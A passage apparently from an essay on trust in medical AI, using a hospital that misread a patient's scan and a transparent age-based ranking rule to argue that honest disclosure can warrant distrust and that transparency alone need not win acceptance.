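A hospital could still write to the son before it has fixed the problem: "We misread your mother's scan, we have not yet found out why, and until we do a doctor will read every scan." The letter might lower his trust in the software, and it should. Jacovi and colleagues call distrust warranted when a system's real failings cause it, and they think developers should want people to have such distrust. If the hospital later finds the fault, fixes it and has an assessor confirm the fix, the son will have a new reason to trust the software.

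The hospital could fully meet the standard with the age rule and still not persuade him to accept the system. It could explain the rule to him truthfully, prove that the system follows no other rule, and let anyone check. He might then trust the system to do exactly what the hospital says, and for that reason refuse to let it rank him when he is 70.
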